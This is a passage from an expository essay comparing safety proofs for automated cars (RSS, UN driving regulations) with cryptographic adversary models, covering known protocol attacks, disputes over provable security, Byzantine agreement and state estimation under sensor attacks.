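This keeps the car moving, but the guarantee now depends on the car choosing the right set of conditions. The probability that it does so matters in the same way as Powell's probability that a system's assumptions hold. Ice is hard to detect because, like the wet road in the ModelPlex example, it may show only when the car brakes. Koopman and colleagues suggest that a car test its brakes occasionally and slow down before bridges in near-freezing weather, but they leave the mathematics of switching to later work.

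### Who chooses the limits

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the limits, because assuming a higher braking rate makes the model true more often but the car less useful. The choice is also partly social. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. A manufacturer that chose its own limits would also have a reason to set them low, since its cars would move faster and more of their collisions would be somebody else's fault under RSS.

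Standards bodies have so far only partly settled what to assume about other road users. The IEEE 2846 standard, published in 2022, lists the kinds of reasonably foreseeable behaviour for which a safety model needs assumptions, such as how hard a leading vehicle may brake, but does not set their numerical values.

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021 for automated lane keeping on motorways, set some numerical limits. Its original text, which Lexploria reproduces, requires a gap of at least 26.7 m at 60 km/h. By the RSS formula, with the same response time, acceleration and leader as in the table, this gap is enough if the follower can be relied on to brake at about 4.7 m/s² or harder. In some situations without a numerical limit, the car must reduce the risk at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated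 vehicles*, a European Commission publication, describes two models of such a driver for three types of motorway event, which are used to separate accidents the car must prevent from those it need not.

The newest UN rules, adopted by a UN forum of governments in June 2026, cover fully automated driving and rely on this comparison much more heavily. Cars will have to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that manufacturers must support their claims with a safety case and may not rely on systems that modify themselves by learning on the road. The rules exist in two versions under separate treaties. One version, UN Regulation 185, is still a draft. A United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than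 a fifth of them do.

Draft guidance on the new rules treats the careful driver as a general concept rather than a set of limits. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, one proposed text would have each manufacturer explain how it applies the concept, allowing for national differences and not presuming that any one approach is better. The American motor vehicle administrators support this flexibility, and told the US government in AAMVA (2026) that they favour performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones. Flexible rules can keep up with technology and suit countries where people drive differently. But a manufacturer that offers an RSS proof as evidence will still have to justify the limits the proof assumes, and assessors in different countries may disagree about them.

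The standard of a careful driver also differs from the RSS goal of never causing an accident. The Scottish Law Commission considered both kinds of standard for self-driving vehicles. Under one, a car would have to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, and under another, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault. Suppose a driver drifts out of her lane and hits an automated car that kept to its RSS limits. The automated car did not cause the collision, so the RSS theorem still holds. But the car could fail the UN standard if a careful human driver in its place would have noticed the drift early and dropped back, avoiding the collision.

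## How cryptography models its attackers

Cryptographers have to plan for opponents who want to cause harm and who choose their method after the design is finished, whereas traffic models assume that most drivers behave reasonably. *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (Goldreich, 2006) therefore argues that designers should assume nothing about an attacker's strategy and can justify assumptions only about the attacker's computing power.

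A security proof starts from an adversary model, which specifies what the attacker can see and do, what counts as success, and limits on computing time and the number of messages. The theorem covers every strategy within those limits, including ones nobody has thought of yet, just as the theorem about the stopping car covers every controller that satisfies condition $C$.

A goal that is too narrow can leave out real harm. *Adversary-Augmented Simulation for Fairness Evaluation and Defense in Hyperledger Fabric* (Mahe, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) simulates attacks on a blockchain system popular with companies. The attacker stays within the number of faulty machines that the system's protocols tolerate, but can still disadvantage a chosen client's transactions. The protocols guarantee that the machines agree on an order of transactions, but not that the order is fair.

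### An attacker who controls the network

Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao published the simpler of the two main models in 1983. Their attacker can read, block and replay every message on the network, and can send new ones. Encryption works like a locked box that only the right key opens. If $\{m\}_k$ is the message $m$ encrypted with the key $k$, and $k^{-1}$ is the key that decrypts it, the attacker's only way to get $m$ out of the box is

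$$\text{decr}(\{m\}_k,\ k^{-1}) = m$$

This is called the symbolic model because it treats messages as symbols rather than strings of bits. A program can then search for any sequence of steps that leads the attacker to a secret. Few real attackers control a whole network, so that part of the model is an over-approximation. A proof against such an attacker also covers weaker ones. Treating encryption as a locked box instead restricts the attacker, and a real attacker may find a way to do what the model forbids.

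In 1995, Gavin Lowe published an attack that shows the kind of flaw the model can be used to find. It targets a protocol that Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder proposed in 1978 to let two people confirm each other's identity. Alice and Bob each send the other a fresh random number, encrypted so that only the recipient can read it. Anyone who returns the number must have been able to decrypt it.

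Suppose Alice starts a conversation with Mallory, a registered but dishonest user. Mallory re-encrypts her messages for Bob and forwards them. Bob replies with a number that only Alice can decrypt. She thinks it came from Mallory, so she follows the protocol and returns the number to Mallory. Mallory can now send it to Bob, who believes he is talking to Alice.

Mallory does all this without breaking a cipher. *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis* (Halpern and Pucella, 2012) explains that earlier analyses gave the attacker full control of the network but assumed he was an outsider with whom nobody would knowingly start a conversation. Lowe found the flaw by letting the attacker also be an ordinary participant. Lowe repaired the protocol by adding Bob's name to Bob's reply, so that Alice would notice that it did not come from Mallory. He then used a model checker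 to search a small version of the repaired protocol, and proved that if the small version was secure, so was one with any number of users.

The symbolic model also misses some obvious attacks. Halpern and Pucella imagine a protocol in which someone sends her secret key over the network one bit at a time. Anyone who listens and knows the protocol will learn the key, but the standard symbolic model has no rule that lets the attacker put the bits together. It also cannot represent an attacker who guesses the key.

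### An attacker who plays a game

Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali laid the foundations of the second model, the computational model, in *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984). Messages in this model are strings of bits, and the attacker may be any algorithm that finishes in a feasible time. Cryptographers now usually define secure encryption as a game between the attacker and an imaginary referee:

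1. The referee picks a secret key at random.
2. The attacker asks the referee to encrypt any messages it likes.
3. The attacker submits two messages of equal length. The referee tosses a coin to choose one and returns its encryption.
4. The attacker may ask for more encryptions, then guesses which message the referee chose.

An attacker that guesses at random wins half the time, so if an attacker wins with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$, its advantage is $\varepsilon$. The scheme is secure if every attacker within the resource limits has a negligible advantage.

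This standard rules out any scheme that always encrypts the same message in the same way, because the attacker could request encryptions of both messages in step 2 and compare them with the one it receives in step 3. A secure scheme therefore has to vary its output, for example by adding randomness. The attacker can also win without recovering a whole message, for example if it can tell an encrypted "yes" from an encrypted "no!".

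### Proof by reduction

Cryptographers cannot test a scheme against every possible attack algorithm. To show that the scheme is secure if a certain problem is hard, they prove the contrapositive, that anyone who can break the scheme can solve the problem. The proof gives a procedure, called a reduction, that turns any successful attacker into a solver for the problem. The reduction runs the attacker as a subroutine and does not depend on how the attacker works.

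Take a generator $G$ that stretches a short secret key $k$ into a long string of bits. To encrypt a message $m$, the sender flips each bit of $m$ where the string has a 1, which cryptographers write as

$$c = m \oplus G(k)$$

In this simplified example, each key encrypts only one message, so the attacker cannot ask for other encryptions. The problem believed to be hard is distinguishing the generator's output from a string produced by coin tosses.

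Suppose some attacker wins the game with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$. A solver receives a string $r$ and must decide whether it came from the generator or from coin flips. The solver plays the referee, using $r$ in place of $G(k)$. It answers "generator" if the attacker guesses correctly and "coin" otherwise.

If $r$ came from coin tosses, the encrypted message is equally random whichever message the solver chose, so the attacker is right exactly half the time. If $r$ came from the generator, the attacker is playing the real game and is right with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$. The solver therefore answers "generator" more often when that is correct, by

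$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon\right) - \tfrac{1}{2} = \varepsilon$$

So if no feasible algorithm can tell the two kinds of string apart by more than $2^{-60}$, no feasible attacker has an advantage above $2^{-60}$. (The solver takes barely longer than the attacker.)

The conclusion depends on the assumption about the generator. Nobody has proved that any such generator exists, and a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, a famous open question in computer science. Cryptographers rely on particular generators because many people have tried to break them and failed.

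Cryptographers try to base a scheme's security on simple assumptions instead of assuming that the whole scheme is secure. Goldreich's reason is that people can judge a simple assumption much better than a complicated one. His example is the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Hard problems have such proofs if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most researchers find it easy to believe that these functions exist, whereas intuition suggests that hard problems cannot have zero-knowledge proofs.

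Reductions usually take more work than a symbolic search, so it is useful to know when a symbolic result also holds in the computational model. In *Reconciling Two Views of Cryptography* (2002), Martín Abadi and Phillip Rogaway proved that if two messages look the same to an eavesdropper in the symbolic model, no efficient algorithm can tell their real encryptions apart. The proof assumes that the encryption meets a strong definition of security and that no key encrypts itself, directly or through a chain of other keys. Later researchers extended the approach, under further conditions, from eavesdroppers to attackers who interfere with messages.

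### Putting a number on the guarantee

In practice, the generator is often a block cipher, which scrambles blocks of $n$ bits under a secret key. AES, the current standard, has 128-bit blocks, and the older Triple DES has 64-bit blocks. In counter mode, the sender encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and joins the results into one long string.

Proofs usually treat the cipher as a random function, which returns an independent random block for each new input. This is slightly wrong. A block cipher is reversible, so two different inputs never give the same output, whereas a random function will eventually repeat a block. An attacker who sees $q$ blocks can look for repeats. There are $q(q-1)/2$ pairs of blocks, and in a random string each pair matches with probability $2^{-n}$, so the chance of a repeat is at most

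$$\frac{q(q-1)}{2} \cdot 2^{-n} \approx \frac{q^2}{2^{n+1}}$$

This is the most that the simplification can hide, so the proof adds it to the attacker's possible advantage.

For AES after $2^{40}$ blocks, or 16 TiB of data, the extra term is $2^{80}/2^{129} = 2^{-49}$, about one in 560 trillion. For a 64-bit cipher after $2^{32}$ blocks, or 32 GiB, it is $2^{64}/2^{65}$, or one half. A 100-megabit-per-second connection carries that much data in about 46 minutes.

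A bound of one half means that the proof no longer guarantees anything useful, though it does not show that an attack exists. In 2016, Karthikeyan Bhargavan and Gaëtan Leurent demonstrated an attack called Sweet32 on 64-bit ciphers in CBC mode, which mixes each block of the message with the previous encrypted block. A repeated encrypted block reveals how two parts of the traffic are related. They recovered a secret login token from several hundred gigabytes of web traffic in less than two days. The attack was consistent with the theory, and anyone could have seen the danger by putting $n = 64$ into the formula. Operators had let connections run past the point where the proof gave a useful guarantee.

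### Attacks from outside the model

In 1996, Paul Kocher showed that an attacker can work out a secret key by measuring how long a device takes to use it. The games used in security proofs did not model this timing, so the theorems did not cover his attack. Power consumption, radio emissions and error messages can leak secrets in similar ways. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) gives the example of the verified kernel seL4, which had a proof of confidentiality, but from which the Spectre attack could still extract secrets through small timing differences.

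Koblitz and Menezes, mathematicians known for their work on elliptic-curve cryptography, doubt in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019) that any formal model can cover all such leaks. One approach assumes that the attacker learns at most a certain fraction of the key's bits, such as half. But how much leaks depends on the device and on how close the attacker can get, so nobody can be sure of the limit. Defences can also conflict. Dummy steps hide differences in timing, but an attacker who deliberately causes errors can tell which steps are dummies, because an error in a dummy step does not change the result.

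A proof about SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote computers, failed for a different reason. *Breaking and Provably Repairing the SSH Authenticated Encryption Scheme* (Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre, 2002) proved several variants of SSH's encryption secure. *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH* (Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, 2009) described an attack that worked against the leading SSH software and would also have worked against an obvious implementation of one of those variants. The attack recovered 32 bits of a message with a probability of about one in 260,000, but an attacker can try again if the same password is sent over many connections.

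The 2002 model treated decryption as a single step that either succeeds or fails, so it didn't include partial messages or distinguish between kinds of failure. A real server receives a message in pieces and has to decrypt the length field first to know how much more to expect. The attacker could learn something about the content of partial messages by observing how the server reacted to them.

The 2017 attack on WPA2, which protects most Wi-Fi networks, did not contradict the existing proof at all. Researchers had proved that WPA2's opening exchange keeps the key secret and confirms who is taking part. Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found a way to make a device install the same key twice, and called the attack KRACK. Reinstalling the key resets a counter, so the device may encrypt two messages with the same string. Combining the two encrypted messages cancels that string out:

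$$(m_1 \oplus s) \oplus (m_2 \oplus s) = m_1 \oplus m_2$$

The key stays secret, as proved, but the attacker learns about the messages. The proof's model did not include when a device installs its key.

Sometimes the proof covers a slightly different protocol from the one that devices run. Koblitz and Menezes describe a 2009 proof about how Bluetooth devices agree on a key. The devices exchange points on a curve, and the proof assumed that they authenticate both coordinates of each point, but real devices authenticated only one. Nine years later, two researchers used this difference in an attack that succeeded a quarter of the time.

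A model can also define an attacker's success too narrowly. The standard definition of a secure digital signature, from 1984, requires that nobody can forge a signature. It does not rule out an attacker creating a new key that makes someone else's existing signature appear to be the attacker's own. In 2015, researchers found that a draft protocol of Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates for websites, was open to this attack, which could have let an attacker obtain a certificate for any website. The developers corrected the protocol before anyone used it.

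### Flaws in verified libraries

Reductions usually concern an abstract scheme, so a programmer can still introduce errors when writing the code. Formal verification can close much of the gap between scheme and code. *Shift left / Shift up* (Ruess and Shankar, 2025) lists cryptographic libraries among the kinds of software that developers now verify "almost routinely", and describes the specification as the weakest point.

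Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, reports how verification has worked in two libraries he helped develop. Firefox and Linux use code from the older one, HACL\*, whose developers generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly from verified source code. In nine years of use, the developers twice found errors in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in about 1,800 lines of unverified code that connect the library to particular computers. Bhargavan also acknowledges bugs in unverified parts of the newer library, libcrux, but writes that nobody had found any in its verified code.

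Symbolic Software (2026), a security company, responded by reporting three bugs in that code. Two were in the specification of ML-KEM, a key-exchange method designed to withstand quantum computers, and the third was in a correctness proof. In *Verification Theatre*, the company's Nadim Kobeissi (2026) has since described thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in verified specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant and a missing step in the specification of ML-KEM. NIST's official record, *CVE-2026-76234* (2026), lists bugs in three libcrux components, one of which did not check secret keys properly.

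If a specification contains an error, the running code may still be correct, but a proof against that specification no longer shows that it is. Kobeissi's paper is a preprint by one side of a public dispute, and libcrux is still in pre-release. His count nevertheless resembles the findings about verified distributed systems, where most bugs were also outside the proved part. He found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified library, but considers Amazon better at documenting what its proofs cover and at rerunning them when the code changes.

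### The dispute over provable security

The best-known criticism of security proofs is *Another look at "provable security"* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2007), which appeared online in early 2006. It argues that presenting results as theorems and proofs often has limited relevance to cryptography and leads to misleading papers. Goldreich wrote an essay in reply, calling these claims "utterly wrong".

The criticism concerns both the word "proof", which suggests a certainty that no statement about a real system can have, and the proofs themselves. The later survey by Koblitz and Menezes lists 35 protocols or types of protocol with published security proofs that other researchers found to be flawed. Some correct proofs rely on the difficulty of problems that hardly anyone had studied. One encryption scheme depended on a new problem that was supposed to take an attacker about $2^{80}$ steps to solve,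 but other researchers recovered the secret key in five minutes.

A correct reduction to a hard problem can also be too weak to matter. Suppose that an attacker needs time $T$ and succeeds with probability $\varepsilon$, and the reduction turns it into a solver that needs time $T'$ and succeeds with probability $\varepsilon'$. The tightness gap is

$$\frac{T'\varepsilon}{T\varepsilon'}$$

For the generator, the gap is about 1. If a gap is $2^{40}$ and the problem takes $2^{128}$ steps, the proof guarantees only that an attack takes at least $2^{88}$ steps. For a central theorem behind lattice-based cryptography, the family that includes ML-KEM, one analysis found a gap of $2^{504}$ at realistic sizes, which is so large that the theorem guarantees nothing at those sizes. The schemes may still be strong, but the evidence for that has to come from failed attempts to break them.

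Goldreich replies that the alternative to rigorous analysis is intuition, which is least reliable against an opponent. The attacker acts after the designer and looks for whatever the designer's intuition missed. Goldreich wants practical systems to have clearly defined goals, clear assumptions and a rigorous argument from the assumptions to the goals. This is a good answer to anyone who would replace proofs with intuition, but Koblitz and Menezes accept that proofs impose discipline, rule out whole classes of attack and let testers concentrate on the rest. They object mainly to how much researchers promise. In 2001, for example, a cryptographer assured users that existing implementations of TLS, which protects web traffic, were safe. He had proved the security of a simplified model that left out the padding used to fill the last block of a message.

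Two years later, other researchers recovered parts of messages by observing how servers rejected incorrect padding. TLS 1.1 made the different rejections take almost the same time, and a 2011 proof showed that the protocol was secure if attackers could not tell the rejections apart. In 2013, attackers measured the remaining time difference. TLS 1.3, published in 2018, dropped CBC encryption, and researchers supported the new version with computer-checked proofs. But in 2019, two researchers found an attack on one of its options that earlier analyses had missed.

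Böhme suggests making this cycle a deliberate method by treating each successful attack as a counterexample, then correcting both the system and the model that failed to exclude it. Researchers did this for SSH. *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption* (Paterson and Watson, 2010) gave a new proof for counter mode that took the 2009 attack into account. In 2012, others developed a general model of messages that arrive in fragments. *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites* (Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues, 2016) corrected this model, extended it to cover tampering as well as secrecy, and used it to prove three newer kinds of SSH encryption secure. Researchers later showed that an attacker could still delete messages from the start of a connection unnoticed, including when the connection used one of those three. The attack begins before encryption is switched on, a stage the 2016 model did not cover.

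A better model also doesn't protect machines that nobody updates. Albrecht and colleagues scanned the internet in late 2015 and found about 17 million SSH servers, of which roughly a million were still vulnerable to the 2009 attack or a variant of it.

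## Whether the cryptographic approach carries over to physical systems

Cryptographers use adversary models to prove useful results about opponents whose methods nobody can predict. Engineers would like to prove similar results about machines whose possible failures can't all be listed. The usual failure models and adversary models compare as follows.

| Question | Failure model of a machine | Adversary model in cryptography |
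|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the bad event? | Usually nobody: it comes from wear, weather or a design error | An opponent who knows the design and picks the most harmful option |
| What does the model bound? | How many parts fail together, and often how large each error can be | Computing time, the number of messages and access to keys |
| Is the interface fixed? | No, because heat, light, vibration and people all reach the machine | Yes in the model, though real devices also leak through timing and power use |
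| Where does the protection come from? | Spare parts, safety margins and physical limits | A secret key and a problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly |
| How do people test the assumptions? | Measurements, fault injection and operating records | Public attempts to break them, often over decades |
| Do separate guarantees combine? | Only if the parts share no cause of failure and affect each other only as modelled | Yes for schemes that meet special definitions, but not always for others |

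### What the two kinds of model share

Both kinds of proof cover every case within their stated limits, so neither needs a forecast of which case will occur. Both also narrow down the cause when a system fails. If an attack within the model breaks a scheme that has a correct and tight reduction, the underlying problem was easier than people believed. If a car with a correct stopping proof hits the obstacle, the delay was longer than 0.3 s, the brakes were weaker than 6 m/s², the distance reading was wrong, or the model did not match the situation. Investigators still have to find out which assumption failed. A reduction identifies the cause more precisely, because it turns the attack into an algorithm that solves one particular problem.

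The Byzantine model is the failure model closest to cryptography's adversary models, because it treats a broken part as an opponent. *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary* (Rosenthal, Maniatis and colleagues) notes that limits on the number of faulty computers can loosely count as an adversary model. *Adversary-Augmented Simulation to evaluate fairness on HyperLedger Fabric* (Mahe, Abdallah and colleagues, 2024) makes the connection explicit by deriving a simulated attacker's powers from the failures that a protocol assumes. If the protocol allows for crashes, the attacker may stop a computer. If it allows for omissions, the attacker may suppress individual messages, and if it allows for Byzantine failures, the attacker may make a computer do anything. The attacker may cause only as many failures as the protocol tolerates. Under every failure model, however, the attacker may read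 a computer's memory, because reading doesn't disturb the system, so failure models don't protect secrets.

The proof that the median (the middle reading) of three range sensors tolerates one broken sensor also holds when an attacker controls that sensor. Suppose each healthy sensor is accurate to within 1 m and the obstacle is 30 m away. Two healthy sensors report 29.2 m and 30.9 m, and the attacker sees both readings before choosing the third. Any report below 29.2 m makes the median 29.2 m, any report above 30.9 m makes it 30.9 m, and any report in between becomes the median. The median therefore always lies between the two healthy readings, so its error never exceeds 1 m. If the car averaged the readings instead, a false report of 1,000 m would give a result of 353 m.

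If the attacker controls two sensors and sets both to 60 m, the median is 60 m whatever the healthy sensor reports, and the theorem guarantees nothing.

The proof covers one bad sensor whatever the cause, but the evidence that only one is bad depends on the cause. Independent random faults rarely affect two sensors on the same trip, but an attacker who finds a flaw in the sensors' software may be able to use it on all three at once. Rosenthal and colleagues studied the same problem in networks that can't survive for long if more than about a third of their computers are hostile. They recommend at least four independent versions of the software, assigned to computers at random, so that one flaw exposes only about a quarter of the network. For the median, three independent makes of sensor would be enough, provided they share no flaw.

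### Recovering a machine's state from hostile sensors

Few machines have three sensors for every quantity, but knowing how the machine moves can make up for some missing sensors. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out when this is possible. They describe the machine and its sensors with two equations:

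$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t, \qquad y_t = Cx_t + e_t$$

The vector $x_t$ is the machine's state at time $t$, such as its position and speed, and the matrix $A$ describes how the state changes at each time step. The sensor readings are $y_t$, and $C$ describes what each sensor would report if nobody interfered. The attacker adds $e_t$, whose entries are zero for healthy sensors and can be any number for the others. The only limit is that the attacker controls at most $q$ of the $p$ sensors. Fawzi and colleagues contrast this with ordinary control theory, in which engineers assume disturbances stay below some size or follow a known probability distribution.

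Their main condition concerns how many sensors can distinguish two possible starting states. Let $z$ be the difference between the two. One can recover the true state from a series of readings exactly when, for every nonzero $z$, more than $2q$ sensors respond to $z$ at least once in the series.

To see why, suppose that only $2q$ sensors respond, and divide them into two halves. If the machine is in the first state, an attacker who controls one half can make those sensors report what they would in the second state. If the machine is in the second state, an attacker who controls the other half can make those report what they would in the first. The readings are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can decide between them. (The proof that three computers cannot tolerate one Byzantine failure uses the same idea.)

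A system's state can be recovered only if the attacker controls fewer than half of the sensors. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all systems reach this limit, so they can tolerate one hostile sensor out of three or four, and two out of five or six.

The state of a car approaching an obstacle at constant speed consists of its distance and its speed. If the car has three range sensors, a difference in distance shows on all three immediately, and a difference in speed shows by the next reading. Three is more than 2 × 1, so the car can recover both numbers without a speedometer, even if an attacker controls one of the sensors. But if a speedometer replaces one of the range sensors, only two sensors respond to a difference in distance. When one reports 30 m and the other 60 m, the car can't determine which is right.

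This ordinary set of sensors is an exception to the rule for "almost all" systems. "Almost all" here means that randomly chosen numbers in $A$ and $C$ would produce an exception with probability zero. But engineers don't choose these numbers at random, and a real sensor often measures only one quantity.

The car with two range sensors can still detect that they disagree, and it can avoid a collision by acting on the shorter distance. But then an attacker who controls one sensor can stop the car at any time by reporting an obstacle that isn't there.

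The method also requires finding the smallest set of attacked sensors that would explain the readings, and no known algorithm does this efficiently in general. Fawzi and colleagues offer a faster version that minimises the total size of the discrepancies instead of the number of suspect sensors, but it may tolerate fewer attacks. They also assume the set of attacked sensors stays the same during the calculation, which is reasonable if an attacker needs much longer than that to take over a sensor. The equations above leave out measurement noise and attacks on the machine's motors or valves. *Secure State Estimation* (2015) extends the approach to noisy sensors, and *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) gives conditions for recovery when the attacker may control both sensors and actuators.

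### How signatures limit a Byzantine component

Cryptography can also limit what a faulty component can do. Without signatures, agreement despite $f$ Byzantine failures requires at least $3f+1$ computers. Three computers, A, B and C, cannot tolerate one failure because if C reports receiving a different order from A than B did, B can't determine whether A sent it or C made it up.

Three computers can tolerate one failure if A signs its orders and no other computer can forge A's signature. If A is healthy and signed only "brake", C has no signed "continue" to pass on, so B can ignore any claim that A sent one. If C does produce a signed "continue", A must have signed both orders and is therefore faulty. B and C show each other the orders they received, so both hold the same signed orders and can apply a rule agreed in advance, such as braking whenever the orders conflict.

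If several computers are faulty, one of them might hold back a signed order and show it to a single healthy computer at the last moment. To prevent this, each computer adds its own signature before it passes an order on, and an order that arrives in round $r$ counts only if it has $r$ different signatures. An order that counts in round $f+1$ therefore has at least $f+1$ signatures. At most $f$ computers are faulty, so at least one signature comes from a healthy computer, which has already sent the order to everyone else.

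Lamport and colleagues showed that signed messages make agreement possible no matter how many computers there are or how many are faulty. A summary of the earlier paper by Pease, Shostak and Lamport, *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, gives $2f+1$ as the number of computers that is enough to tolerate $f$ faulty ones with signatures. Both can be right, because agreeing on what a sender sent is easier than computing a correct result. If the computers vote on the result of a calculation, the healthy ones still have to outnumber the faulty ones.

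A signature also doesn't make a message true. A hostile sensor with its own valid key can sign a false distance, so two such sensors out of three still control the median. The protection lasts only while the keys stay secret, and Rosenthal and colleagues call that secrecy "not a robust assumption". They mention a survey in which most commuters at a London station reportedly offered to reveal their passwords for a ballpoint pen.

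### Attackers who can turn a valve

An attacker standing next to a machine may be able to attack it without sending a message. Rocchetto and Tippenhauer (2016), in *CPDY*, therefore add physical actions to the Dolev–Yao attacker, who controls the network but cannot break encryption. They modelled a tank from a water-treatment testbed. A motorised valve lets water into the tank, a pump removes it, and a manual valve sits between the tank and the pump.

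In the first version, a central controller receives the tank's water level over a network. An automatic verifier found that the standard attacker could make the tank overflow by blocking the message that it was full. In the second version, a local controller operates the valve and pump without using the network. The verifier found no attack by the standard attacker, but an attacker with physical access could open the inlet and close the manual valve by hand. In a third version, the attacker could also heat the tank until the pressure burst it. Each analysis took less than two seconds.

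The analysis is fast because the rules describe the physics very roughly. For example, one rule is that the water rises if the inlet is open and the pump is off. It leaves out how fast the water rises, just as the Dolev–Yao model leaves out the mathematics of the cipher. The rules also limit even a strong attacker to the laws of physics, so the attacker cannot create energy or move infinitely fast.

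But the verifier found the heating attack only after the two researchers had written a rule for heating. It can't find an attack that freezes the outlet pipe unless someone writes a rule for that too, so a finding of no attack covers only the listed actions. The rules also can't show whether the operators would have a minute or an hour to notice that the tank was filling.

Dax and Künnemann (2021), in *On the Soundness of Infrastructure Adversaries*, show how to check such a list, though for attacks on the internet rather than physical plants. They examined an existing set of 16 rules describing how a country could spy on email. One rule covers an attacker who controls the route between a mail server and its resolver, the computer that looks up internet addresses for the server. The attacker can falsify those addresses unless the domain being looked up signs its records with DNSSEC.

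Dax and Künnemann call a list of rules sound if every attack in a more detailed model of the protocols corresponds to a sequence of those rules. To prove this, they check that whenever something goes wrong in the detailed model, the conditions of a matching rule were already true. To avoid repeating the proof for every possible network, they built one model in which the attacker chooses how the computers are connected. This model over-approximates all the networks that the rules describe, and an automatic verifier completed its part of the proof in about ten seconds.

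While building the model, Dax and Künnemann found two flaws in the original list of rules. It had no rule that an attacker who controls a domain also controls the internet address behind it. It also assumed that DNSSEC protects the connection between a mail server and its provider's resolver, although mail servers usually do not check the signatures themselves. They corrected both flaws before completing the proof, which covers only the core email protocols. They did not prove that every attack the rules allow is possible in the detailed model, so a damage estimate based on the rules is an upper limit.

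Someone could try to justify the rules for the water tank in the same way, by comparing them with a detailed model of flow, heat and pressure. Such a proof would still depend on that model being complete. The email protocols have published specifications that define the messages computers should exchange, but no specification lists every way heat or force can reach a tank.

### Assumptions that conflict

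Two analyses can each be correct and still fail to protect a machine if they rely on different assumptions. In *Eliminating Inter-Domain Vulnerabilities in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ruchkin, Rao and colleagues found three incompatible views of a car's sensors. Reliability engineers assume that sensors fail independently and that a working sensor is trustworthy. Security engineers expect an attacker to compromise several sensors together. Control engineers who use the results of Fawzi and colleagues assume that enough sensors are trustworthy and that the set of attacked sensors doesn't change.

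The example is a car that follows another. It measures distance with a laser sensor (lidar) and radio messages from other cars, and speed with a speedometer and GPS. The attacker can falsify only the radio messages and GPS. In fog, the lidar may stop working, which leaves the radio messages as the only source of distance data. The attacker can then report a longer distance and make the car brake too late. Neither the reliability analysis, which included fog, nor the security analysis, which included the attacker, covered both together.

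Ruchkin and colleagues consider this attacker harmless in clear weather, because half of the sensors for each quantity are then trustworthy. But Fawzi and colleagues require fewer than half to be under attack, so exactly half is too many. If the lidar reports 30 m and the radio 60 m, the car cannot recover the true distance even in clear weather. Ruchkin and colleagues were writing about mismatched assumptions, so their own mismatch shows how easily an assumption can change between fields.

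Making a machine more reliable can also make it less secure. Suppose a car uses the median of the readings from two lidars and one radio receiver. An attacker who can falsify radio messages controls one of the three readings. If engineers add two more receivers because the first often breaks down, the same attacker controls three of the five and can choose the median.

An engineer can avoid the conflict by counting faults and attacks together. If $c$ of the $n$ sensors stop reporting and the attacker controls $a$ of those that remain, the median is safe as long as

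$$n - c > 2a$$

Tolerating one silent and one hostile sensor therefore requires at least four sensors. If fog can silence every lidar at once, $c$ has to include all of them.

Ruchkin and colleagues propose that each analysis state its assumptions and guarantees in a formal contract, which a tool can check whenever the design changes. Their tool could check some of these contracts, but not yet the one about how many sensors were trustworthy. They also warn that security makes it hard to verify components separately, because most security concerns affect many components at once.

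Cryptographers have definitions intended to solve this problem, including universal composability, which Ran Canetti introduced in 2001. A protocol that meets this definition remains secure when it runs alongside arbitrary other protocols. But the proof covers only what its model includes, as the attack on Wi-Fi showed.

### What physics does not supply

Encryption favours the defender because each bit added to a key doubles the number of possible keys while adding very little work for the defender. A computer that tried $10^{18}$ keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try every 128-bit key. Redundant sensors give the defender no such advantage, because the defender must add two sensors for each additional one that an attacker must corrupt to control the median. The attacker needs two sensors out of three, three out of five, or four out of seven.

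Some physical limits, such as the speed of light, are more certain than any assumption in cryptography. A car can use the speed of light to guard against thieves who relay the radio signal from a key inside the owner's house. If the key's reply arrives within 20 nanoseconds, not counting processing time, the key is at most 3 m away, because light can travel only 6 m in that time and the signal has to make a round trip. Such limits apply to distance, speed and energy, but not to how many brake circuits can fail on one trip.

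Cryptographers also deal with open interfaces, but they can often narrow them, for example by writing code that takes the same time for every key or by having a server discard any message without a valid signature. A car can't limit its cameras to authenticated light, because it needs ordinary light from its surroundings to detect the road.

Overestimating the threat also has different consequences in the two fields. A cryptographer who overestimates an attacker can often compensate with a longer key, whereas an engineer may find that no machine is safe in the worst case. This can happen even in a purely digital system. Rosenthal and colleagues worked on a network in which libraries keep copies of academic journals. They drew on the internet worms of the early 2000s and assumed that an attacker could use a million computers for 100 hours, appear under a million addresses and eavesdrop on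 a tenth of the system. They concluded that a design was unlikely to survive such an attack unharmed, and that nobody could afford to test one that seemed to. They aimed instead to make the system fail slowly enough for people to intervene. This is a sensible goal for a library, but people could not intervene in time in a car that needs to stop within three seconds.

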